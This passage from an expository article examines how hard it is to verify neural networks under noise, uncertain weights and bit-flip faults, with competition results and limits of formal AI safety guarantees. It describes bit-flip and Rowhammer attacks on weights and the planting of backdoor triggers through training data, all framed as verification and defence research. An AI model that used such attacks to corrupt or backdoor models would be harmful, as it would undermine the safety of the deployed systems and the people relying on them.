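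Estimating the maximum more accurately remains hard under noise. At $\sigma = 2^{-11}$, the total error averages at most about $0.0087m$, so the noisy maximum is nearly always at least $0.324m$ for a satisfiable formula and at most $0.309m$ for one that is far from satisfiable. An algorithm that estimated the noisy maximum to within 2 per cent could tell these cases apart. Unless NP is contained in BPP, no such algorithm runs in expected polynomial time on the noisy versions of every base network.

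### Randomly initialised networks

Networks with purely random weights have far fewer linear regions than the worst case, in which the number can be exponential in the number of units. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, found that at random initialisation the average number of regions along an interval of inputs is proportional to the number of units times the interval's length. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) illustrates this with two randomly initialised networks, a shallow one with 114 pieces and a deep one with 110.

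Random biases help to explain these low counts, even when the noise is small. In a network with one input between 0 and 1, a unit creates a new piece wherever the number it receives crosses a threshold set by its own noisy bias. If that number rises and falls by a total of $V$ over the interval, a Gaussian bias of standard deviation $\sigma$ leads to at most about $0.4V/\sigma$ crossings on average. A network with $N$ units then has at most about $0.4NV/\sigma$ pieces on average, where $V$ is the largest such total for any unit.

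Noise can thus make verification easy for one-input networks of any depth, provided that $V$ stays polynomial, because an algorithm can work through the pieces from left to right in expected polynomial time. Froese and colleagues prove that, without noise, deciding whether a one-input network is ever positive is NP-hard if the depth is unlimited. They write the indices of several variables as the digits of a single input, and each of the first hidden layers extracts one digit. On a unit interval, the slopes of these networks grow exponentially with the number of digits, so $V$ is exponential and the bound above is useless for them.

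With more inputs, even random networks have many regions. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), the expected number for $N$ units and $d$ inputs is at most of order

$$\frac{(TN)^d}{d!}$$

when $N$ is larger than $d$, where $T$ is a constant that depends on the network's parameters. Depth no longer appears in the exponent, but the input dimension does. With $T = 1$, 1,000 units and ten inputs, the formula gives about $3 \times 10^{23}$. When there are no more units than inputs, the bound is $2^N$, the same as in the worst case.

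These counts limit how long enumeration takes, but we can infer much less from them about the best verifier. A monotone network may have an enormous number of regions and still need only one run. The averages also don't describe every network that training can produce. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (Milkert, Hyde and Laine, 2023) restricts the weights so that a network of depth $d$ starts with exactly $2^d$ regions and keeps them throughout training. For convex functions of one variable, this made the networks several orders of magnitude more accurate than randomly initialised ones. Spielman and Teng quote Alan Edelman's warning against linking a random matrix with the intuitive idea of a typical one, and the same caution applies to random networks.

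### Training for stable units

The number of regions also matters less if few ReLUs switch within the box. A ReLU is stable on a box if it is active at every input in the box or inactive at every one. A stable ReLU can be replaced by a linear function if it is active and by zero if it is inactive. Sälzer and Lange's method for a fixed number of ReLUs therefore still runs in polynomial time when only the number of unstable ReLUs is fixed. A network with 10,000 ReLUs, of which 15 are unstable, needs at most 2^15 = 32,768 linear programs.

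*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a solver that first eliminates every ReLU it can prove stable. It then handles some of the others exactly and replaces the rest with looser linear constraints. If this easier problem has no violating input, neither does the original, so the solver can stop without splitting on the remaining units.

Training can increase the number of stable units. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) lists training for stability among the known ways to make verifiers scale to larger networks. If a trained network has only $k$ unstable units on a given box, then $2^k$ linear programs are enough, which bounds the running time. However, training is not guaranteed to make $k$ small while keeping the network accurate, and a larger box can make more units unstable.

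Small random noise seldom changes which units are stable. Suppose a unit's inputs are 784 pixels between 0 and 1, and its weights are much larger than $\sigma$, with about half of them positive. At $\sigma = 2^{-11}$, noise typically moves the unit's largest possible pre-activation by about 0.01. If that maximum was −0.1 in the base network, the unit remains inactive on the whole box. In the clause network, every literal unit has pre-activations ranging from −1/2 to 1/2, so it stays unstable under noise of this strength.

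## Verification when the weights themselves are uncertain

Random errors in a network's weights mostly cancel, but an attacker can choose errors that add up. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports an attack on a binarised ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, each storing little more than a sign. Flipping one chosen sign reduced accuracy by 0.14 per cent, flipping three reduced it by 61 per cent, and flipping ten reduced it by 96.5 per cent.

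Attackers can cause such flips without access to the network. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads neighbouring rows of a memory chip until charge leaks and a stored bit changes. Other weight errors occur without an attacker. Analog chips introduce a small error into every weight, and quantisation rounds every weight to a few bits. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) describes how some weights get stuck at zero or one in memristive hardware, which stores weights as electrical resistance. A guarantee has to hold for whichever errors occur, so a verifier must treat even accidental errors as if an adversary had chosen them.

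### Two questions about a box of weights

Let $W$ be a box that gives each stored weight an interval, such as 0.5 ± 0.001. Wurm studies two questions about a network $g_\theta$ whose weights $\theta$ may lie anywhere in $W$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{fault reachability:}\quad & \exists\,\theta \in W\;\; \exists\,x \in X:\; g_\theta(x) \text{ is unsafe},\\
\text{robust safety:}\quad & \forall\,\theta \in W\;\; \forall\,x \in X:\; g_\theta(x) \text{ is safe}.
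\end{aligned}$$

An attacker wants a yes to the first question, and a certifier wants a yes to the second. Linear constraints on the outputs define what counts as unsafe.

Wurm distinguishes stored weights from the edges of the network. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at every position of an image, so many edges share a single stored number. If a fault corrupts that number, the weights on all those edges change by the same amount.

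### Why the constraints become polynomial

When the weights are known, the term $\theta y$ in a unit's sum is a constant times an unknown activation, so fixing the activation pattern leaves a linear program. If $\theta$ is also unknown, $\theta y$ is a product of two unknowns, and the constraints are no longer linear. A signal that crosses $d$ uncertain edges is multiplied by $d$ unknown weights.

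In a chain of two edges, both edges can read the same stored weight $\theta$, which lies between 1 and 2. If the units are identity units, which output their sum unchanged, and the input is fixed at 1, the output is $\theta^2$. If an output of exactly 2 is unsafe, the only fault that causes it is $\theta = \sqrt 2$, which is irrational. The earlier NP proofs certified "unsafe" with an activation pattern or a short rational input, and that certificate has no counterpart here. We could still describe $\sqrt 2$ as the positive solution of $\theta^2 = 2$, but no known kind of description stays short for every large system of interacting polynomials.

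The class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, captures this kind of difficulty. It contains the problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. For example, the system $xy = 1$, $x + y = 3$ has the real solution $x = (3 + \sqrt 5)/2$, $y = (3 - \sqrt 5)/2$, but $xy = 1$, $x + y = 1$ has none. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) describes the class as a version of NP in which certificates may contain real numbers and the checker calculates with them exactly.

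Every problem in NP is also in ∃ℝ, since the equation $x(1 - x) = 0$ forces a real variable to be 0 or 1. Whether the two classes are equal is open, though most theorists expect ∃ℝ to be larger. With fixed weights, the complexity of reachability depends on the activation function. It is NP-complete for ReLU and, according to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), ∃ℝ-hard for many curved activations.

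### Wurm's reduction

Wurm proved in September 2026 that fault reachability is ∃ℝ-complete, even for networks made entirely of identity units. With fixed weights, such a network is a linear function that linear programming can verify in polynomial time.

The proof starts from a restricted kind of polynomial system. Each variable lies in a given interval within $[\tfrac12, 2]$, and each constraint has the form $a + b = c$ or $a \cdot b = 1$. These two forms are enough to build squares, because

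$$\frac1x - \frac1{x+1} = \frac{1}{x^2 + x}.$$

Inverting $x$ and $x+1$ and subtracting the results gives $1/x - 1/(x+1) = 1/(x^2+x)$. Inverting this and subtracting $x$ gives $x^2$. Products then follow from $2xy = (x+y)^2 - x^2 - y^2$. Abrahamsen, Adamaszek and Miltzow showed how to scale and shift the numbers so that everything stays in the permitted range.

In Wurm's network, the input is fixed at 1 and each variable becomes an uncertain weight on an edge from the input, so the unit at the end of that edge has the variable's value. A constraint $a + b = c$ needs no new weights because it is a linear equation between outputs.

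An inversion needs one further weight, $q$, which two edges read. Suppose the constraint is $a \cdot b = 1$, with $a$ between 0.79 and 0.81 and $b$ between 1.24 and 1.26. The network has four outputs:

| Output | Path from the input | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $v_a$ | one edge with weight $a$ | $a$ |
| $v_b$ | one edge with weight $b$ | $b$ |
| $m$ | an edge with weight $a$, then an edge with weight $q$ | $q a$ |
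| $o$ | one edge with weight $q$ | $q$ |

The weight $q$ has the same interval as $b$, and an output is unsafe if $o = v_b$ and $m = 1$. The first equation implies $q = b$, so the second becomes $ab = 1$. The weights $a = 0.8$ and $b = q = 1.25$ satisfy both. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 1.24$, the first equation gives $q = 1.24$, so $m = 0.992$ and the output is safe.

The construction would fail if the two edges had separate weights. An adversary could then use 1.24 on the edge to $o$ and 1.25 on the edge to $m$, which satisfies both equations although $ab = 0.992$.

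All the values in the network are positive, so replacing the identity units with ReLUs changes nothing. For robust safety, Wurm adds up the absolute errors of all the equations, computing each absolute value with two ReLUs, as in $|x_1 - x_2|$. The total is positive for every choice of weights exactly when the polynomial system has no solution. Robust safety for ReLU networks is therefore complete for ∀ℝ, the class of complements of ∃ℝ problems. Identity units cannot compute absolute values, so the argument doesn't work for them, and Wurm leaves that case open.

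Verification stays hard when hardware tolerances are tighter. For any constant $c$, the theorem holds even if none of the $P$ weights can deviate by more than $P^{-c}$, which is one millionth for 1,000 weights and $c = 2$. Wurm derives this from a result of Abrahamsen, Miltzow and Seiferth, who proved that the restricted polynomial systems stay ∃ℝ-complete when every variable's interval shrinks at any chosen polynomial rate.

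Wurm says that he used the language model Claude to propose some of the formal problems and to draft arguments, and that he checked every proof. This reduction is short enough to check by hand.

### Why mixed-integer solvers do not carry over

Many exact verifiers rely on mixed-integer linear programming. Deciding whether a mixed-integer program has a solution is in NP, because a certificate can list the values of the integer variables and a linear program can find the rest. If a polynomial-time algorithm could translate every fault-reachability problem into a mixed-integer program, this ∃ℝ-complete problem would be in NP, and ∃ℝ would equal NP. Wurm concludes that developers cannot extend these verifiers just by adding the weights as variables. He points instead to methods from polynomial optimisation, such as splitting the weight intervals into smaller and smaller pieces.

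This conclusion depends on sharing. Wurm lists as open the case in which every uncertain weight acts on only one edge, but an encoding from 2020 appears to place it in NP. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, studied networks whose weights have independent intervals. Suppose a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and multiplies an activation $y \ge 0$. The product can be any number $z$ with

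$$0.9\,y \le z \le 1.1\,y.$$

These constraints are linear and no longer contain the weight. After solving for $y$ and $z$, we can recover the weight as $z/y$. If $y = 0$, any allowed value works. If $y$ can be negative, the certificate must also record its sign, because the inequalities reverse when $y$ is negative.

The replacement is not exact if two edges share a weight. With activations 2 and 3, it would allow products of 1.8 and 3.3, which require the shared weight to be both 0.9 and 1.1. *Interval Linear Algebra and Computational Complexity* (Horáček, Hladík and Černý, 2016) illustrates the same effect with a number between −2 and 1. Its square lies between 0 and 4, but multiplying the interval by itself as if the two factors were independent gives −2 to 4.

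For a fully connected network with independent tolerances, existing mixed-integer solvers can decide fault reachability exactly, that is, whether some weights within tolerance produce a fault. Wurm's broader remark that these solvers cannot handle analog hardware applies to convolutional layers and other shared weights, and to properties that compare two runs of one network, since both runs use the same weights. Even without sharing, uncertain weights make the problem computationally harder. Horáček and colleagues report that deciding whether $Ax = b$ has a solution for some matrix $A$ in a box is NP-complete, and this is fault reachability for a single layer of identity units.

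A polynomial-size encoding can still be slow to solve. When Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal encoded a collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 units, the commercial solver Gurobi never returned an answer. To get one, they had to merge units into a much smaller network, which loosened the bounds.

Wurm also leaves open the complexity of the case with a single faulty weight. If the weight acts on one edge, the replacement above applies. If it acts on several, we can guess the activation pattern, which leaves a linear program whose coefficients depend on one unknown number $\theta$. The coordinates of each corner are ratios of polynomials in $\theta$, and polynomial-time algorithms can decide whether a system of polynomial inequalities in one variable has a solution. The pattern and the choice of corner are then enough for a certificate, so this case also seems to be in NP. Wurm does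 not give this argument, but he considers ∃ℝ-hardness unlikely here.

### What exact equality contributes

Wurm's unsafe region is defined by exact equations, so his hard instances have no margin. The ∃ℝ-hardness disappears if the certifier accepts a small output tolerance, as the following calculation shows.

Suppose the verifier must answer "unsafe" if some weights and input in their boxes push the output above $\tau + \gamma$, must answer "safe" if none push it above $\tau$, and may give either answer otherwise. Rounding all the weights and inputs to enough digits changes the output by less than $\gamma$. The number of digits is polynomial in the network's size and $\log(1/\gamma)$, because each layer multiplies an error by at most its width times its largest weight. The rounded numbers form a short certificate, which brings the problem back into NP. A mixed-integer program of polynomial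 size can also represent this version, with a binary variable for each bit of each weight.

The NP-level hardness, by contrast, still holds with a margin. The sensitivity lemma for the clause network bounds the effect of every error by its absolute value, so it covers adversarially chosen errors as well as random ones. If no weight or bias moves by more than 0.0007, the output moves by at most about $0.0161m$, which is less than the margin of $m/60$. The verdict is therefore the same for all weights and biases in the box, and deciding robust safety is at least as hard as distinguishing satisfiable formulas from those that are far from satisfiable.

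| | Random noise | Box, shared weights | Box, one edge per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the weights? | Chance | An adversary | An adversary |
| When? | Once, before the verifier runs | Together with the input | Together with the input |
| What must the verifier cover? | One noisy network | Every network in the box | Every network in the box |
| Complexity for ReLU networks | No expected polynomial time unless NP ⊆ BPP (Soltanalian) | Finding a fault is ∃ℝ-complete, proving safety ∀ℝ-complete (Wurm) | Finding a fault appears to be NP-complete |

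### Exact verification against bit flips

A bit flip can change a stored weight to only finitely many values, which keeps the fault question in NP. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a sound and complete verifier for this case. It checks a network over a whole input region, assuming that the attacker can change one parameter by flipping up to a set number of its bits. In an 8-bit weight, for example, flipping the sign bit turns 85 into −43.

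Flipping up to four bits of an 8-bit weight can produce 162 faulty values, so a network with 52,460 parameters has about 8.5 million faulty versions. BFAVerifier checks all of a weight's faulty values together by replacing the weight with an interval that contains them and calculating bounds on the output. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the interval and tries again. On the 8-bit networks this took about 15 GPU-hours, compared with 488 for checking each faulty network separately.

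A mixed-integer solver checks any parameters that this stage cannot clear. The program has a binary variable for each possible faulty value and allows only one to be chosen. The product of a binary variable and a bounded activation can be written with linear inequalities, so the problem Wurm describes for continuous weights does not arise.

Zhang and colleagues tested the verifier on handwritten digits and on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of one hour per task:

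| Networks | Parameters per network | Tasks decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 small digit classifiers | 8,280 to 52,460 | 2,160 of 2,160 |
| 45 collision-avoidance networks | about 13,300 | 147 of 165 |
| Digit classifiers with five hidden layers of 100 units | 129,900 | 306 of 360 |

In the collision-avoidance tasks, the verifier found a successful attack in 133 cases and proved safety in 14, although all the networks satisfied their specifications before the bit flips. For the small 8-bit digit classifiers, it found attacks in 69 of 120 tasks with a single flip and no change to the image.

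Zhang and colleagues tried the interval stage on networks of up to six million parameters, using a random sample of at most 200 parameters per layer. This stage cleared about 95 per cent or more of the sampled parameters across all their digit classifiers at every setting. This does not certify the large networks, since one vulnerable parameter outside the sample is enough for an attack.

They did not try to verify networks with ordinary 32-bit floating-point weights. Flipping one exponent bit can turn 0.078125 into $1.25 \times 2^{124}$, and they argue that attackers can almost always compromise such networks, so testing is more useful than proof.

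### Bounds for many small changes

When all the weights can change a little, practical methods are no longer exact. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (2023) calculates output bounds that hold for every weight, bias and input in given intervals, in time polynomial in the network's depth and width. The bounds are sound but may be too loose to prove that a safe network is safe.

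Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, bound the smallest weight change that can alter the classification of one given input. Let $\gamma$ be the lead of the correct class over the runner-up, and suppose that moving the list of weights by a distance $d$ moves the list of class scores by at most $Ld$. Any change $\Delta\theta$ that alters the answer then satisfies

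$$\|\Delta\theta\|_2 \ge \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

If only the last layer changes, $L$ is the Euclidean norm of that layer's input vector. If the correct class leads by 3 and $L = 10$, the smallest change that can erase the lead has size $3/(10\sqrt2)$, or about 0.21. An adversary can reach this bound by raising the runner-up's score by 1.5 and lowering the correct class's score by 1.5.

Random noise changes the lead much less than an adversarial change of the same total size. In a last layer with 512 inputs and ten classes, noise of size 0.21 spread over all 5,120 weights typically changes the lead by about 0.04. The adversary's change has about 70 times the effect because it is in the direction that reduces the lead fastest.

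The bound applies to any architecture and to changes in several layers at once, so it is useful for checking compression. An attacker can plant hidden behaviour that appears only after compression, and Evans and Tanner use the bound to find compression levels that cannot activate it. But the bound covers one input at a time, and it is a guarantee only if $L$ is a true upper bound. For trained networks they estimate $L$, and an estimate that is too low would make the bound too optimistic.

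For large language models, researchers mostly test defences against known attacks. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) transforms a model's 8-bit weights and then measures how well the model withstands random and gradient-guided bit flips. *SANAI* (2026) instead embeds error-correcting parity bits in the weights so that the system can recover from flips. Verification can reduce the overhead of such protection. Zhang and colleagues suggest using BFAVerifier to list every parameter that might be vulnerable, possibly as few as 0.01 per cent of the network, and protecting only those.

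## What the result means for verification as a safety tool

Soltanalian's theorem concerns the worst base networks an adversary can find. Exact verifiers do much better on the networks that researchers submit for checking. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, returned the correct verdict on 3,164 of 3,373 instances, with an average time limit of about 140 seconds. The theorem is consistent with this success but rules out one tempting explanation of it.

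### How verifiers avoid checking every case

Most tools start with a quick search for a violating input. If that fails, they try to prove safety by bounding the output with linear functions. Suppose a hidden unit receives a number $z$ between $L < 0$ and $U > 0$. Then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{U(z - L)}{U - L} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

In the two-unit network that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ on the unit square, each unit receives a number between −1 and 1. The linear upper bounds on their outputs are $(x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$ and $(x_2 - x_1 + 1)/2$. These add up to 1, so the network's output is at most 1, whereas bounding each unit separately gave a bound of 2. This proves safety for $\tau = 1.2$ without splitting into cases. α,β-CROWN passes such linear bounds through the network layer by layer on a graphics processor, and tunes the slopes $\alpha$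 to tighten them.

For the clause network, these bounds fail on the first attempt. (The calculations for the clause network in this section are new.) When every input is 1/2, a clause contributes −1/6, but the linear bounds allow it to contribute 1/3. They therefore allow an output of $m/3$ for every formula, satisfiable or not, which is above the threshold of $19m/60$. Noise at $\sigma = 2^{-11}$ moves the bounds too little to change this.

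The verifier then has to branch. In the example with eight clauses on three variables, the maximum is 7/3, the threshold is 5/2 and the linear bound is 8/3. Splitting the box at $a = 1/2$ leaves the bound at 8/3. Splitting on $b$ as well lowers it to 7/3 in all four parts, which proves safety. Four cases are enough here, but the number can grow exponentially on larger formulas.

Mixed-integer solvers use nearly the same bound. When they temporarily let each unit's yes-or-no variable take any value between 0 and 1, their constraints reduce to the upper line above. Other verifiers borrow from SMT solvers, which combine logical search with arithmetic. NeuralSAT, for example, uses a logical variable for whether each unit is on or off. When the bounds rule out a combination of on and off units, it adds a clause so that it skips that combination later.

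*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools were converging on bound propagation with branching, run on graphics processors. Tools of this kind also did best in 2026.

### What the tools decided

The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks and 467 networks. α,β-CROWN's results on some of them show how much the difficulty varies:

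| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved safe | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
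| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Network size is a poor guide to difficulty. The input region matters too, and some of the VGG-16 instances change only one pixel. The overall success rate of 94 per cent also depends on the mix of benchmarks. It falls to 91 per cent without the sentence classifiers, which supply almost a third of all instances. But the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude instances that simple bounds could already prove, so ordinary test images would probably be easier.

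Tools have improved greatly on the collision-avoidance networks, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each decided all 186 instances, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Year-to-year progress is harder to measure because the benchmarks change. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when Kaulen and colleagues counted 2,575 decided instances, 1,493 of them safe. However, that competition's main track had only 16 benchmarks.

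Timeouts are still a serious problem for research on robust classifiers. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them certifiable, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. The worst case was a wide network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The verifier certified 60.3 per cent of the images and timed out on another 14.3 per cent, so the share on which this network is robust could be anywhere from 60.3 to 74.6 per cent. The range for a narrower network is 66.0 to 72.6 per cent, so these results don't show which of the two is more robust.

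### Why success does not contradict the theorem

No finite set of benchmarks can contradict a theorem about how running time grows, even a set built from an NP-hard problem. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, using gadgets inspired by those of Katz and colleagues. Four tools decided all 100 formulas, with about 100 seconds for each. Ordinary SAT solvers also handle random formulas of this size easily.

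However, this benchmark would stop working if noise were added to its networks. Their second output is zero when every input is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise, and the specification accepts only inputs where this output is at most zero. If noise raises that output's bias by 0.001, the specification accepts no input, and every formula appears unsatisfiable.

Trained networks are often easier to verify than the worst case, and the fact that their weights are generic, with no exact coincidences among them, is not enough to explain why. The noisy clause networks also have generic weights, yet verifying them is still hard unless NP is contained in BPP.

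The explanation must therefore lie in something that many trained networks have and clause networks lack. One plausible candidate is that most units in these trained networks are stable on a small input region, so there is little to branch on. In the clause network, every literal unit is unstable. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's tool ReluSplitter uses the link between stable units and verification difficulty to make the same property harder to verify, by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function with fewer stable units.

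A verifier can skip branching only if its bounds overestimate the network's maximum by less than the margin, so a wide margin is not enough by itself. For example, if exactly a tenth of the clauses are false under the best assignment, the clause network has a margin of $m/60$, but the linear bound overestimates its maximum by $m/30$.

### Noise as a preparation step

A developer might add a little noise to a model before verifying it, hoping to break up whatever makes verification slow. This may help on a particular model, but it isn't guaranteed to help in general, even if the developer draws fresh noise after each timeout.

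The resulting proof also applies to the noisy copy of the network rather than the original. The developer has to either deploy that copy with exactly the weights the verifier checked or use the proof to bound the original's output. To do the latter, let $W$ be an upper bound on how much the noise changed the output anywhere in the input region. If the noisy copy's output never exceeds $\tau - W$, the original's never exceeds $\tau$. But the verifier then has to prove a stricter property, and $W$ can be large in a deep network.

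### What developers can do instead

One option is to train networks so that they are easier to check. Kaulen's classifiers show both the benefit and the cost. He trained two of the narrower CIFAR-10 networks for different amounts of change in each pixel's brightness:

| Permitted change per pixel | Correct on unmodified images | Certified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
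| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

The verifier times out less often on the network trained for larger changes, but that network is much less accurate on ordinary images. Developers can also choose a restricted architecture with a fast verification algorithm, if it suits the task.

Sound but incomplete bounds take less computation than exact verification. Kaulen entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, that searches for a violating input and then calculates linear bounds without branching. It found 1,007 violations and 544 proofs, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 of the 121 instances that the winner proved, but it proved none of the hard instances from Kaulen's own classifiers. Developers can therefore try bounds first and use branching only on the instances that remain unresolved.

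Statistical guarantees can cover networks that are too large for either method. NNV, the tool in fifth place, includes a method based on conformal prediction, which uses a sample of inputs to give a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. A simpler calculation gives a similar kind of guarantee: if 3,000 random inputs produce no violation, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one input in a thousand is a violation. That may be enough for random sensor errors, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If a violation requires each of 100 coordinates to fall within a particular tenth of its range, a random input has at most a $10^{-100}$ chance of being a violation.

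Finally, a developer can aim for a proof about one particular model. The theorem does not rule this out, and a long computation may be acceptable for a model that will fly an aircraft for years. But others should be able to check the proof independently. In the competition, a "safe" verdict counts as correct unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, which placed tenth overall, received full marks for reporting all 200 vision-transformer instances safe, although no other tool proved more than 123. The benchmark's creators warn that this set may fail to expose unsound verifiers because they removed most instances with known violations.

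Verifiers sometimes return wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require a checkable proof for every "safe" verdict. Such a proof could list the cases and the bound for each, which a much simpler program could confirm. The proof for the eight-clause network would need only four cases.

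### Whether stronger provers change this

AI systems now write good verifiers. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, with 3,108 correct verdicts and no penalties for wrong ones.

A strong AI prover could also find arguments that branching misses. For example, the claim that $n + 1$ pigeons can fit in $n$ holes, with at most one pigeon in each, can be written as an unsatisfiable formula. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that resolution, the kind of reasoning behind classical SAT solvers, needs exponentially long proofs to refute these formulas, although a short counting argument refutes them all. Some networks may well have short safety proofs that today's verifiers can't express.

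An AI prover combined with a proof checker is itself a verifier, so the theorem applies to it no matter how many individual problems it solves.

Some safe networks may also have no short proof of safety. If NP ≠ coNP, every proof system leaves some safe networks without one, and the clause networks show that noise is unlikely to change this. Suppose that, for every safe base network, most noisy copies had short proofs of safety. We could then convince a sceptic that a formula is unsatisfiable by translating it with Håstad's reduction, building the clause network, letting the sceptic draw the noise, and supplying a proof that the noisy network is safe. If the original formula were satisfiable, the noisy network would almost always be unsafe and so have no such proof. Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have a short randomised proof. By a result of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos, the polynomial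 hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

### Choosing what to prove

Even an instant verifier would prove only that the network, as a mathematical function, meets the given specification. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a guarantee for real-number arithmetic need not hold for the deployed network, which computes in floating point.

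Some useful specifications are easy to write. A regulator may require that a credit-risk score never falls when a risk factor rises. Wurm shows that checking this for a ReLU network is coNP-complete, like ordinary verification, and that existing verifiers can do it once someone has translated the requirement into an ordinary verification problem. Privacy is harder to specify. Checking that a secret input never affects the output is also coNP-complete, but Wurm considers this the wrong condition for a trained model because even a negligible influence violates it. Users want the secret to have no appreciable influence, and he places checking that one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

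Language is harder still. The competition's sentence classifiers come from the safeNLP benchmark. One of them recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. A separate language model first turns each sentence, along with generated variations of it, into lists of numbers. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains them all.

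Two tools decided all 1,080 of these instances, so running time is not the obstacle, but nothing guarantees that a new paraphrase falls inside the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence. For a large model that writes text, a specification of "harmless" would have to cover whole conversations and their effects on people.

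### Backdoors

A backdoored network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. An attacker can plant one through the training data. Wurm considers triggers that occupy a known set of input positions and take values from a finite list. The question is whether

$$\exists\,\text{trigger}\;\; \forall\,\text{input containing it}:\;\; \text{the network chooses the attacker's class.}$$

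Checking a network for one given trigger is an ordinary verification problem, but a ten-by-ten patch of black or white pixels allows $2^{100}$ triggers, or about $10^{30}$.

Wurm proves that the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, which puts it at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one above robustness checking. He reduces from the problem of deciding whether the variables $u$ in a formula can be set so that no setting of the variables $v$ satisfies it. The trigger encodes $u$, and the rest of the input encodes $v$. The network counts satisfied clauses and outputs the attacker's class only if the count is below $m - 1/2$. A trigger therefore works exactly when it leaves the formula unsatisfiable.

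Therefore, no detector can solve the problem with polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This is a worst-case result, so many actual backdoors may be easier to find. It also depends on triggers taking their values from a finite list. If they can take any real values, the attacker can set a coordinate to 1/2, which makes a variable and its negation both count as false in Wurm's network. His reduction then fails, and he leaves the hardness of that version open.

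Wurm compares this with a cryptographic result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir. They showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor so that no efficient algorithm can tell the network from an honestly trained one. Their result matters more when the attacker is skilled, because it shows that particular backdoors can be undetectable, while Wurm's classification shows only that some instances are hard.

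### Resting AI safety on formal guarantees

Some researchers want formal guarantees to be central to AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as infrastructure that society already holds to high standards. Above some threshold of risk or capability, the paper would require developers to show that a system is safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence. Its approach combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

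Soltanalian's theorem limits the verifier in this plan but doesn't refute the plan. Developers need a proof only for the systems they deploy, and they can design those systems with the proof in mind. But they can't count on a tool that quickly certifies any network they happen to train.

A benchmark from the 2026 competition is a small example of the whole approach. The task is to verify that a controller keeps a simplified drone stable in two dimensions. The benchmark uses a ReLU network trained to approximate the drone's motion as its model of the world. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both decided all 80 instances and proved 68 of them safe. Those proofs apply to the approximation, so they protect an actual drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

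Critics of the wider programme focus on this gap. Engineers can measure the error for a drone, but physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for calculating what a general AI system's actions will do to people, and nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one biological proposal would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He welcomes using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other safety work. He also expects that developers who built only verified software instead of general AI could not compete.

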